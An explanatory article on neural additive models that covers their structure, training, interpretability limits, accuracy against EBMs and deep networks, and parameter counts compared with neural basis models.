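# Neural additive models: one network per feature, and the limits set by parameters, overfitting and the number of features

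## What a neural additive model is

A neural additive model (NAM) is a machine-learning model for tables with one row per patient, house or loan applicant and one column per feature (a recorded quantity such as age or income). It has a separate small neural network for each feature, adds the networks' outputs and a constant, and turns the sum into a prediction. Because each network receives only one feature, a graph of its output against that feature's value shows everything the network does. A NAM with 17 features can be fully described by 17 such graphs and the constant.

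Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, proposed the design as a compromise between deep neural networks and linear regression. An ordinary deep network mixes all its inputs, which tends to make it accurate but prevents even its builders from tracing how it reached a given output. Linear regression is easy to trace, but it fits only a straight line to each feature. A NAM can fit any curve that a neural network can produce to each feature, but it does not mix the features. This makes it a type of generalized additive model (GAM), an older class of statistical models, and it differs from other GAMs mainly in how it computes the curves.

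### The equation and its parts

Every GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here x1 to xK are the values of K features for one case, y is the quantity to predict, and E[y] is its expected value, the average outcome among cases with those feature values. Each f is a shape function, which depends on only one feature. Its value for a case is that feature's contribution. The bias, b, is the same for every case. In a NAM, a separate neural network, called a feature network, computes each shape function, and training adjusts all the feature networks together.

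The link function g is needed because a sum of curves can take any value, while many outcomes are limited to a range. A probability, for example, must stay between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logit, which converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give log-odds of about −2.2, 0 and about +2.2. The inverse of the logit, the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the sum s back into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues give the logistic function as their example of a link, though strictly the link is the logit. When y is a plain quantity such as a house price, g can be the identity, which leaves values unchanged, and for counts it is commonly the logarithm. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2026) use these three links in *neuralGAM*, which describes a software package for fitting such models.

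Linear and logistic regression are the special case in which every f is a straight line. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) shows why it helps to allow curves, using 1,030 samples of concrete described by eight features. The concrete's compressive strength rises almost linearly with its cement content but follows complicated curves in water content and age, so the slope of a linear fit would give a misleading picture of the effect of water or age.

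The equation does not fix the vertical position of each shape function. Adding 5 to every value of f1 and subtracting 5 from every value of f2 moves both plots but leaves all predictions unchanged. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, call this the most salient way in which an additive model fails to have a unique solution. The standard fix is to centre each shape function by subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to b. If a function takes the values 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 on a training set of three cases, its average is 0.6, so the centred values are −0.4, −0.1 and +0.5, and b goes up by 0.6. Zero on the plot then marks the feature's average contribution, and points above or below it show contributions that are higher or lower than average.

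Centring also lets a modeller delete a curve without shifting the average of the sum. Agarwal and colleagues suggest doing this for a model of reoffending trained on criminal records from Florida, which assigned Black defendants a higher risk through its curve for race. They would keep race in during training so that the bias is visible, then set the curve for race to zero.

With a logit link, centring makes b the average log-odds over the training cases. The probability that corresponds to b need not equal the overall rate of the outcome, and it is lower than that rate when the outcome is rare and risks vary widely. Centring also fixes only the constants, so if the features depend on one another, quite different sets of curves can still give nearly the same predictions.

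### One prediction by hand

Suppose a NAM predicts death in intensive care from three features: age, heart rate and bilirubin, a by-product of the breakdown of red blood cells. The numbers below are invented, but they raise or lower the risk in line with the curves that Agarwal and colleagues obtained from MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care records. In those curves, risk climbs with age, is lowest at heart rates of 60 to 80, and rises significantly once bilirubin passes 15 to 20.

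| Term | Patient's value | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias b | – | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | 84 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Heart rate | 72 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Bilirubin | 22 | +0.6 | −0.8 |

The total for this patient is −0.8. The logistic function converts it to a predicted risk of death of 1/(1 + e^0.8), or about 31%.

If the same patient had a normal bilirubin level, where the curve stands at −0.1, the total would drop to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. The gap between the two points on the bilirubin curve is 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2, so high bilirubin doubles every patient's odds of death compared with normal bilirubin. The change in probability depends on the patient's other features. For a young adult with the same heart rate whose age contributes −1.7, going from normal to high bilirubin raises the risk from 1.6% to 3.2%. That is an increase of under two percentage points,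 compared with almost thirteen for the older patient. People who read the vertical axis of these plots as probability will get the sizes of effects wrong.

The model in this example can be drawn as three curves because each function takes a single feature, but this also limits what it can express. If high bilirubin multiplied the odds by more in old patients than in young ones, three single-feature curves could not represent that. The model would need an interaction term, which is an added function of two features.

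### What "exact" covers

Agarwal and colleagues claim that the plots are "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". This is true in the ordinary sense of the words, because anyone with the printed curves, the value of b and a calculator can reproduce the model's output, as the table above does, to the precision the printing allows.

Explanations of black-box models usually come from a separate method applied after training. LIME, a widely used one, randomly perturbs an input many times, collects the model's outputs for the perturbed copies, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results. This simple model is the explanation. SHAP, another common method, divides a prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. Zhang and colleagues class both as methods that only approximate a model's behaviour. *CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which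 proposes a competitor to NAMs, cites research in which such after-the-fact explanations could be unfaithful to the original model's predictions. LIME's explanation can disagree with the model because the two are separate. This cannot happen with a NAM, whose curves are the model.

A curve can describe the model's computation exactly and still reflect a quirk in how a hospital collected its data. In the MIMIC-II model, for example, one feature measures how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood, and its risk curve drops suddenly at 332. Most patients had never had the measurement taken, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the mean, which was 332. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient seems fine in that respect, so the patients given this value tended to be healthier, and the curve drops there even though the value has no medical significance.

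In a better-known case, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) built GAMs to predict pneumonia risk in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, and the curves showed a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma than for others. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, attributes this to the aggressive care that asthmatics get when they come in with pneumonia, which lowers their risk. Chest pain and heart disease showed the same reversal. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, a neural network from the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody knew about the ones for chest pain and heart disease until they appeared in the GAM's plots.

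Caruana (2022) says that whether the asthma curve is wrong depends on how the model is used. An insurer who wants to predict which patients will die can use it unchanged, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first must repair it, because sending asthmatics home would remove the care that made them look safe. Agarwal and colleagues accept that NAMs, like all GAMs, are not causal models, and that their plots don't show what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure.

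Exact curves are also of little use when the features mean nothing to the reader. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are, and most of the features in one of their test datasets are not. The dataset holds 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. For confidentiality, its publishers replaced every column except time and amount with the output of principal component analysis, which blends the original columns into new ones. The NAM detects fraud well there, and its curves are as exact as any other NAM's, but a bank clerk or a customer would learn very little from a curve over an unnamed blend of undisclosed quantities.

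### From smoothers to neural networks

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the family and already standardized each function to an average of zero. They mostly estimated the functions by fitting a straight line again and again in a moving window of neighbouring points. This is simpler than using splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials and which they mentioned as one of several alternatives. Splines became the traditional choice afterwards, and later accounts tend to credit Hastie and Tibshirani with using them.

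*Generalized Additive Neural Networks* (Potts, 1999) introduced neural networks to additive models. Like today's NAMs, it used one network per feature, but each network started with only four parameters, from one hidden unit and a direct linear connection. A person then inspected plots of the remaining errors, added or removed units by hand, and refitted the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this manual work kept the networks very small, typically at one hidden unit per feature, and they never became accurate or scalable.

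Lou and colleagues got better results by building shape functions from ensembles of small decision trees, which they compared with splines on eleven real datasets. With the standard spline GAM's average error set to 1.00, their best tree-based version had an error of 0.95. A random forest, which can combine features freely, had 0.84, and linear and logistic regression had 1.45. Lou, Caruana and colleagues added selected pairs of features in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), and the 2015 pneumonia study applied the approach to medicine.

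*Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model that, like the NAM, adds the outputs of separate subnetworks, but feeds each subnetwork a weighted mixture of features. Agarwal and colleagues returned to one feature per network, now with hundreds or thousands of hidden units and automatic training.

### The rival built from trees

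The tree-based line continues as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the model most papers compare NAMs with. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation under that name in *InterpretML*. An EBM has the same equation as a NAM, with optional terms for pairs of features. It learns its shape functions through boosting, in which each new small tree fits the error left by the earlier trees, and bagging, which averages over trees grown on random resamples of the data.

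Training cycles through the features one at a time, taking a very small step on each. The small steps keep the order of the features from mattering, and the cycling reduces the problems caused by correlated features. After training, the trees are no longer needed. Each shape function acts as a lookup table, so a prediction takes only a few lookups and an addition. For that reason, Nori and colleagues count EBMs among the fastest models at prediction time, though they note that training is somewhat slower than for similar methods.

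NAMs and EBMs are close in accuracy. For house prices in California, Agarwal and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.562 for NAMs and 0.557 for EBMs, against 0.728 for linear regression and 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network. They prefer neural networks more for their flexibility than for their accuracy. A NAM can share curves between several prediction tasks or form part of a larger network that is trained as a whole, and trees do not readily allow either. They also say that accurate tree-based GAMs need millions of trees for each shape function, while a NAM uses an ensemble of 2 to 100 networks.

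### Three charges

That last comparison seems at odds with the most common complaint about NAMs, which is that they are too big. Duong and colleagues object that a separate network for every feature requires a great many parameters, that models of this kind are prone to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases), and that feature-by-feature explanations become unreadable for humans when there are many features. Their own model, CAT, first groups the features into broader concepts.

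Other researchers make the same criticisms as Duong and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues describe the neural basis model, in which all shape functions draw on one shared set of learned curves, as a more parameter-efficient alternative to the NAM. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo write that NAMs can overfit, and attribute this to the sharp activation functions, hidden units that Agarwal and colleagues designed to let the curves jump. Duong and colleagues are promoting a rival model, and Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo a rival package. This does not make their criticisms wrong, but claims that NAMs have "many parameters" and are "prone to overfitting" need figures to support them.

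The original paper partly supports the critics. Agarwal and colleagues say that strong regularization, meaning penalties and random deletions that constrain the curves during training, is crucial with their special units. They promise a view of the whole model on a single page only for data with a small number of inputs. Their credit-score model has 24 features, so there are 24 curves to read.

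## Building and training the feature networks

The modeller chooses how to encode the features, what kind of network to give them, and how many copies of the whole model to train. These choices affect the size of a NAM and the shape of its curves. Agarwal and colleagues made them for five datasets, most of which later papers on additive models reuse.

| Dataset | One row | Features | Outcome to predict |
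|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Patient in intensive care | 17 | Death |
| Credit Fraud | Card transaction | Time, amount and undisclosed blends | Fraud |
| FICO | Credit application | 24 | FICO credit score |
| California Housing | Californian district | 8 | Median house price |
| COMPAS | Defendant in Broward County, Florida | Race, sex, charge degree and others | Reoffending |

### Preparing the features

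A feature network takes a single number, so the modeller first converts every column to numbers, then rescales them to a common range, such as −1 to 1. Without rescaling, one network would receive ages in the tens and another incomes in the tens of thousands, and the same training settings would be unlikely to suit both. The modeller can convert the values back to years or dollars for the plots.

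Coding categories as numbers can impose a false order on them. One FICO column records a customer's worst payment trouble of the past year on a scale from 0 to 9. Codes 1 to 4 run in order from 120 or more days late to 30 days late. But 5 and 6 mean an unknown delinquency, 7 means the customer has never been late, and 8 and 9 mean "all other". A network's smooth curve treats 7 and 8 as close, although their meanings are not. The usual remedy is a separate yes-or-no column for each category. Such a column has only two values, which a straight line fits as well as any network does, so Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo let categorical features enter their model as linear terms.

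The modeller also has to decide how to handle missing values. Filling them with the mean caused the drop at 332 in the MIMIC-II oxygen curve. A modeller can add a yes-or-no column for "not measured", which gives a skipped measurement its own contribution.

### Two kinds of feature network

The usual building block of a neural network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. One of the two feature networks that Agarwal and colleagues use has three layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLUs, and tends to learn smooth curves.

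They wanted an alternative because curves in real data sometimes jump, and a smooth curve would miss the jumps. In MIMIC-II, for instance, the risk of death climbs as systolic blood pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, and drops a little just past each of these values, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatment at those levels.

The alternative network has one layer of 1,024 exp-centred units (ExUs). Each unit computes

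h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

where x is the feature's value, training sets w and b, and f is a ReLU capped at 1. The output is 0 until x reaches b. It then climbs with slope e^w until it reaches 1, and stays there. The climb therefore takes up 1/e^w of the input range. The last column of this table converts that width to years, for ages from 20 to 100 rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| w | Slope e^w | Width of the climb | Width in years of age |
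|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.135 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.018 | 0.7 |

With w = 4 and b = 0.3, the output is 0 at x = 0.300, about 0.55 at 0.310, and 1 from about 0.318 onwards. The feature network adds up 1,024 such steps, each with its own weight, so the curve jumps up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative.

An ordinary unit can be just as steep, but it needs a weight of about 55, and training changes weights in small increments. In an ExU, raising w from 3 to 4 increases the slope from 20 to 55. Without the cap at 1, the unit in the example would keep rising to about 38 at the right-hand end of the range, and other units would have to cancel that out.

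Even ExUs learned jagged curves poorly from standard starting weights, so Agarwal and colleagues draw each initial w from a normal distribution with a mean between 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The curve is then jagged before training begins, and training has to smooth it wherever the data follow a smooth curve.

### The toy test

To compare the two kinds of unit, Agarwal and colleagues made artificial data whose true curve consists only of jumps. They placed 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for each point, and used it to generate 100 yes-or-no labels, for 10,000 cases in total. They trained each network for 10,000 passes through the data. A single layer of 1,024 ReLUs and the three-layer network both learned fairly smooth curves, while the ExU network followed the jumps much more closely. The widths in the table help to explain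 this. Neighbouring points lie 0.020 apart and a unit with w = 4 completes its climb in 0.018, so the network can set its height at one point almost independently of the next.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the test deliberately measures a network's ability to overfit. The probabilities are random, so there is no pattern to generalize and the network can only memorize them. They add in a footnote that the ReLU networks fail only under mini-batch training, where each update uses a random portion of the data, and not when each update uses all of it. So a ReLU network can represent the jagged curve, but the usual training procedure doesn't find it.

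The choice between ExUs and ReLUs made less difference on real data. In MIMIC-II, both reached an AUC (a score for yes-or-no predictions, with 1 as the maximum) of about 0.829, although the ExU curves were jumpier, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the extra jumps are real. ExUs did better on card fraud, with 0.980 against about 0.974. After tuning, Agarwal and colleagues used ExUs for these two datasets and ReLUs for the other three. They give no firm rule for choosing and call the design of better units an open problem.

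### Training the networks together

Training adjusts all the feature networks at once, using backpropagation to calculate how the error would change with each weight. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, the error, or loss, for one case is −log p if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. The 84-year-old patient in the earlier example had a predicted risk of death of 31%, so the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the patient dies and about 0.37 if the patient survives.

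Write y = 1 for death and y = 0 for survival. The derivative of the loss with respect to the sum of the contributions is then p − y, and for any weight θ in the network of feature k, the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂θ = (p − y) × ∂fk(xk)/∂θ

The factor p − y is the same for every network. If the patient dies, it is −0.69, and the update raises the age curve near 84, the heart-rate curve near 72 and the bilirubin curve near 22. The networks affect one another only through p. Once the age network accounts for most deaths among older patients, p is more accurate and the other networks have less error to correct. When two features carry much the same information, how the effect is split between them can differ between training runs.

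Agarwal and colleagues trained with Adam, a method that adapts the size of each update, on batches of 1,024 cases. They reduced the learning rate by 0.5% after every pass through the data, which halves it about every 138 passes. They trained for at most 1,000 passes, stopping earlier if results on separate validation cases warranted it. They added penalties to the loss to reduce overfitting. They then centred each curve by subtracting its average and adding it to the bias.

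Another option is to train the networks one at a time. The package by Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo does this with backfitting. For each feature in turn, it subtracts the constant and all the other features' curves from the outcome, trains that feature's network for a single pass on what remains, and centres the resulting curve. It repeats the cycle until the curves hardly change. For outcomes such as yes-or-no answers or counts, an outer loop first converts the outcome to a scale on which subtraction makes sense. EBMs cycle through their features in a similar way.

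A third approach requires no training on the new data. GAMformer, a 2024 model, takes the whole training table as input and produces the shape functions in a single forward pass. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes it as the first foundation model for GAMs.

### Ensembles and plots

One training run gives one set of curves, and a different random start or sample would give slightly different ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained many copies. They divided each dataset into five parts and held out each part in turn for testing. From the remaining data they drew 20 random splits into training and validation cases, trained a NAM on each, and combined the 20. (The EBMs in their comparison had 100 splits.)

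An average of 20 NAMs is still a NAM if the modeller averages their outputs before converting them to probabilities. Its age curve is the average of the 20 age curves. If the modeller averages the 20 probabilities instead, the averaged curves generally no longer reproduce the prediction exactly, because the logistic function is not linear.

On MIMIC-II, the ensemble raised the AUC only from about 0.829 to about 0.830. It is more useful for the plots. Agarwal and colleagues draw each copy's curve as a thin, semi-transparent blue line over pink bars that are darker where there are more data. Where the lines coincide over dark bars, the shape is probably not an accident of one training run, but where they spread apart over a white background, a handful of cases is determining the curve.

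In the credit-score model, for example, the predicted score rises as customers use up to about 10% of their credit limit, then falls as they use more. Agarwal and colleagues trust this curve, though it looks odd at first, because most customers are in that low range and every copy of the model learned a similar shape.

Agreement and density can still mislead, because all the copies learn from the same records and will agree on a quirk in them. In the MIMIC-II oxygen plot, for example, the data are densest at 332, the value filled in for missing measurements.

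Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo get an uncertainty band from a single trained model. They keep dropout (the random deletion of units) on during prediction, run the model many times, and use the spread of the results. This avoids training many copies, but the band comes from variations on one trained network rather than from fresh samples of the data.

### Accuracy in the 2021 results

The 2021 published version of the NAM paper compared NAMs with EBMs, two simpler models and two kinds of black box. CART is a single decision tree, and XGBoost is a large ensemble of boosted trees. The deep network had ten layers of 100 units. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the other two, which give the root mean squared error (RMSE).

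| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Credit Fraud (AUC) | California Housing (RMSE) | FICO (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| CART | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

Agarwal and colleagues give the house prices in millions of dollars, but the commonly used version of the dataset uses units of $100,000, and the errors fit that version. An RMSE of 0.562 is then about $56,000. They also describe the AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, which seems doubtful for the fraud data. Only one transaction in 579 is fraudulent, so an AUC of 0.975 would mean that plain logistic regression catches nearly all the frauds with hardly any false alarms. The values look more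 like the area under the ROC curve, the measure they use for COMPAS, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

NAMs and EBMs each have the best score in two columns, but their margins are small compared with the variation across the five test parts. How much keeping the features separate hurts performance depends on the dataset. The NAM matches the deep network on MIMIC-II and the fraud data, but on California Housing the deep network's error is 12% lower. Location probably accounts for part of this gap. The NAM's longitude curve jumps near 122.5°W for San Francisco and near 118.5°W for Los Angeles, but it makes the same adjustment for every district at a given longitude, regardless of latitude.

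### Several tasks at once

Agarwal and colleagues let one NAM predict several outcomes, or tasks, by giving each feature several subnetworks. Each task combines these in its own weighted sum, so the reader still sees one curve per feature for each task and can ignore the subnetworks.

They tested this on six artificial tasks that shared two of their three curves, with 2,500 training cases. The average squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the shared one. If the 5/6 they give for the noise is its standard deviation, no model could get below about 0.69, so sharing removed nearly all of the avoidable error. The gain on COMPAS, with men and women as separate tasks, was much smaller. The AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, well within the variation between test parts. The curves were more informative, showing that charge degree mattered almost twice as much for women as for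 men. The single-task model could not show this because it uses the same charge degree curve for both sexes.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2021 results cover four datasets and come from the team that proposed the model. Later studies are broader, but most test other GAMs.

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs. It concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, though GAMs could still be less accurate fairly often, or slightly less accurate on average.

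In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) performed best in regression, but there was no stable ranking in classification. To represent GAMs, Billa and colleagues chose the EBM and IGANN, a boosted additive model made of shallow networks, partly because Kruschel and colleagues had found these two offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability. They tested neither the original NAM nor black boxes such as XGBoost.

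The EBM does worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system. After tuning and ensembling, the EBM scores 1292, compared with 1569 and 1552 for the neural networks RealMLP and TabM, and 1532 for the boosted-tree package LightGBM. RealMLP's 277-point lead over the EBM corresponds to winning about five contests in six. Even without ensembling, tuned LightGBM reaches 1450. EBMs can include terms for pairs of features, so a model restricted to single-feature curves would be unlikely to do better.

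Results look much more even in the literature on applications. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that used both GAMs and neural networks on the same data, covering 430 datasets. According to the papers' own conclusions, neural networks did better on 27% of the datasets, GAMs did better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. The papers gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were promoting another model.

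Doohan and colleagues therefore also analysed the reported scores, using the logarithm of the GAM's error divided by the network's error. This value is zero for a tie and positive when the network has the lower error. The California Housing result above would be log(0.562/0.492), or +0.13. Across the review, the values scatter around zero. On AUC, GAMs did better on small datasets before 2017 and networks did slightly better on large ones until about 2015, but neither difference is significant in later studies.

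The review and *TabArena* cover different neural networks, so their results do not really conflict. The median dataset in the review has 1,400 rows and seven predictors. Of the networks with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer, and the median reported parameter count was 21. Who ran the comparison, and how, also seems to have mattered a great deal, since differences between papers accounted for 97% of the variation in AUC that the recorded characteristics left unexplained. Most papers gave too little detail about their GAMs for the review to analyse them by type, so its results don't show how NAMs in particular perform.

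A modeller with a thousand rows and a few features therefore has little reason to expect an additive model to be less accurate than the alternatives. With more data and well-tuned competitors, it probably will be less accurate, and the gap will be largest where combinations of features matter. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly concludes that GAMs remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but give up accuracy for interpretability where high-order interactions dominate.

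### Using a NAM to explain another model

If the loss of accuracy is too great, or the black box is already in use and its owner won't replace it, a NAM can serve as a surrogate. It then learns from the black box's outputs instead of recorded outcomes, and its curves describe approximately how the black box behaves.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2020) describe two ways to explain a black box with an additive model. For a global explanation, they run the black box on the original dataset and fit an additive model to its outputs. For a local explanation, they follow LIME's procedure around a single case but fit an additive model instead of a linear one. Their own additive model uses boosted trees, but they present it as a modification of the NAM. They warn that a NAM may overfit small datasets in the global version.

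The 2021 experiments include an example of each use, although the paper does not present them that way. The COMPAS model is trained on records of who reoffended, so its curve for race shows a pattern in those records rather than how the proprietary COMPAS score works. The FICO model is trained on credit scores, which a proprietary formula produces, so it is in effect a surrogate for that formula. Its RMSE of 3.49 measures how closely it imitates the score, not how well it predicts who will repay.

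The surrogate's curves are exact only for the surrogate. How far they apply to the black box is a question of fidelity, and the way to measure it is to compare the two models' outputs on cases that the surrogate did not train on. Suppose a house sold for $300,000, the black box predicted $340,000 and the surrogate predicts $300,000. The surrogate is right about the house, but it is $40,000 out as a description of the black box. For numerical outputs, a convenient measure is

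fidelity = 1 − Σ(F(x) − G(x))² / Σ(F(x) − F̄)²

where F(x) is the black box's output for a case, G(x) is the surrogate's, and F̄ is the average of the black box's outputs. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant.

For yes-or-no predictions, comparing the two models' probabilities or log-odds is better than counting how often they predict the same class. In the fraud data, a surrogate that labels every transaction legitimate would match an excellent fraud detector about 99.8% of the time without explaining anything about how the detector works.

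Low fidelity can come from the additive form itself, and more training won't fix that. Suppose the black box multiplies two independent features, x1 and x2, that each average zero. The best additive approximation of x1 × x2 is a constant, with a fidelity of 0. Both of its curves are flat, so a reader who saw only the plots would conclude that neither feature matters, even though together they determine the output.

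A local surrogate can succeed in the same situation. Near x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the product is close to 3x1 + 2x2 − 6, and the error is at most 0.01 if neither feature moves by more than 0.1. The surrogate's fidelity has to be measured on fresh points from that neighbourhood, and its curves can't be relied on for cases further away.

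## Counting parameters and choosing a smaller model

Duong and colleagues complain that a NAM has many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. We can check this from its layer sizes alone. In the three-layer feature network of 64, 64 and 32 ReLUs, each unit has one weight per input, plus a constant.

| Layer | Weights + constants | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First, 64 units | 1 × 64 + 64 | 128 |
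| Second, 64 units | 64 × 64 + 64 | 4,160 |
| Third, 32 units | 64 × 32 + 32 | 2,080 |
| Output | 32 × 1 + 1 | 33 |
| Whole network | | 6,401 |

Many implementations add batch normalization, which keeps the units' outputs in a steady range during training and has two parameters per hidden unit. For 160 hidden units, this adds 320 parameters, bringing the total to 6,721. The ExU network has 1,024 units but only 3,073 parameters, because each unit has just w, b and an output weight, and the network adds one final constant.

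A NAM has one such network per feature, so its total is about 6,721 times the number of features. This matches the totals that Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan published in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022). For the 8 features of California Housing, the product is 53,768, and they report 54K. For their 39 FICO features it is 262,119, and they report 262K. (Their FICO task also differs from that of Agarwal and colleagues. They give each category its own yes-or-no column, and they predict whether applicants repay within two years instead of predicting the credit score.)

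Their largest dataset, Newsgroups, is used to predict which of 20 discussion groups a text came from, and each of its 146,016 words is a feature. The feature networks alone would have 981 million parameters. With several classes, each feature also needs a weight per class to scale its curve, which adds 2.9 million parameters and gives the reported total of 984 million.

A NAM can be smaller than a black-box model. On California Housing, it has fewer parameters than the deep network in the 2021 comparison, which has ten layers of 100 units and about 92,000 parameters. But each extra feature adds 6,401 parameters to the NAM and only 100 to the deep network, so the NAM is larger when there are 15 or more features.

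Some of that growth is unnecessary, because a NAM that treats all columns alike uses thousands of parameters for every yes-or-no column. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo avoid this by entering these columns as linear terms.

### The neural basis model

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan's own remedy is the neural basis model (NBM), in which all features use the same network. The network takes one number, x, and outputs B numbers, h1(x) to hB(x). These are the basis functions. Each feature i has its own B coefficients, and its shape function is

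fi(x) = ai1 h1(x) + ai2 h2(x) + ... + aiB hB(x)

Suppose B is 3 and the network outputs 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 when x is 0.4. If the coefficients for age are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.4, an age that rescales to 0.4 contributes 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the coefficients for heart rate are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, a heart rate that rescales to 0.4 contributes −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4. The network processes the two values separately, so each feature still has its own curve, and the plots are as exact as a NAM's.

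Training adjusts the shared network and all the coefficients together, so the basis functions suit the task. Every feature's curve in an NBM has to be a weighted sum of the same B basis functions, which can limit the shapes it takes. Radenovic and colleagues use 100 basis functions. With up to 100 features, this need not restrict the curves, since each feature could in principle have its own basis function. With thousands of features, many have to share. Radenovic and colleagues expect this to do little harm because features in large datasets are usually correlated. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the smoothness of the curves and the distribution of the data, the number of basis functions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. When they varied B on three datasets, accuracy did not change much.

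The shared network has layers of 256, 128 and 128 units and 100 outputs, which makes 512 + 32,896 + 16,512 + 12,900 = 62,820 parameters. Each feature then adds 100 coefficients. Both kinds of model also have one weight per feature for combining the curves, so the ratio of their sizes for D features, without batch normalization, is

NAM / NBM = 6,402 D / (62,820 + 101 D)

The two parameter counts are equal when D = 62,820 / (6,402 − 101), or about 10. The NAM is about 4 times as large at 39 features, 9 times at 100, and 39 times at 1,000. As D grows, the constant 62,820 becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 6,402 / 101, or about 63.

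These figures depend on the sizes of both networks. The NBM has fewer parameters than a NAM made of ExU networks once there are more than about 21 features. The NBM's advantage shrinks when there are many classes, because both models then need a weight for every combination of feature and class. For a task with 278 features and 1,486 bird species, Radenovic and colleagues report 2.3 million parameters for the NAM and 0.5 million for the NBM, a ratio of less than 5.

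### Accuracy with a shared basis

The table gives their main results for models without interaction terms. Higher scores are better except on California Housing, which uses RMSE. FICO uses AUC, Common Objects uses mean average precision (a score for detecting objects in images), and the rest use the share of correct answers. The task in CoverType is to predict which kind of tree dominates a patch of forest. CUB and iNaturalist are collections of bird photographs, from which another network first extracts features such as striped wings. A dash means Radenovic and colleagues give no result.

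| Dataset | Features | Linear | EBM | NAM | NBM | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 0.735 | 0.559 | 0.572 | 0.564 | 0.501 |
| FICO | 39 | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| CoverType | 54 | 0.725 | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.969 |
| CUB | 278 | 0.745 | – | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| iNaturalist Birds | 278 | 0.393 | – | 0.419 | 0.423 | 0.458 |
| Common Objects | 2,618 | 0.192 | – | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.238 |
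| Newsgroups | 146,016 | 0.824 | – | – | 0.845 | 0.849 |

The EBM beats the NBM on California Housing and CoverType, although Radenovic and colleagues write that NBMs perform best among all the GAMs. The NBM beats the NAM on all six datasets here that have results for both models, and on eight more in a separate table. Most of the margins are tiny. On MIMIC-II, for example, the AUC is 0.855 for the NBM and 0.854 for the NAM. One of the larger gaps is on Epsilon, a benchmark with 2,000 features, where the NBM's error rate is 10.4% and the NAM's is 10.8%.

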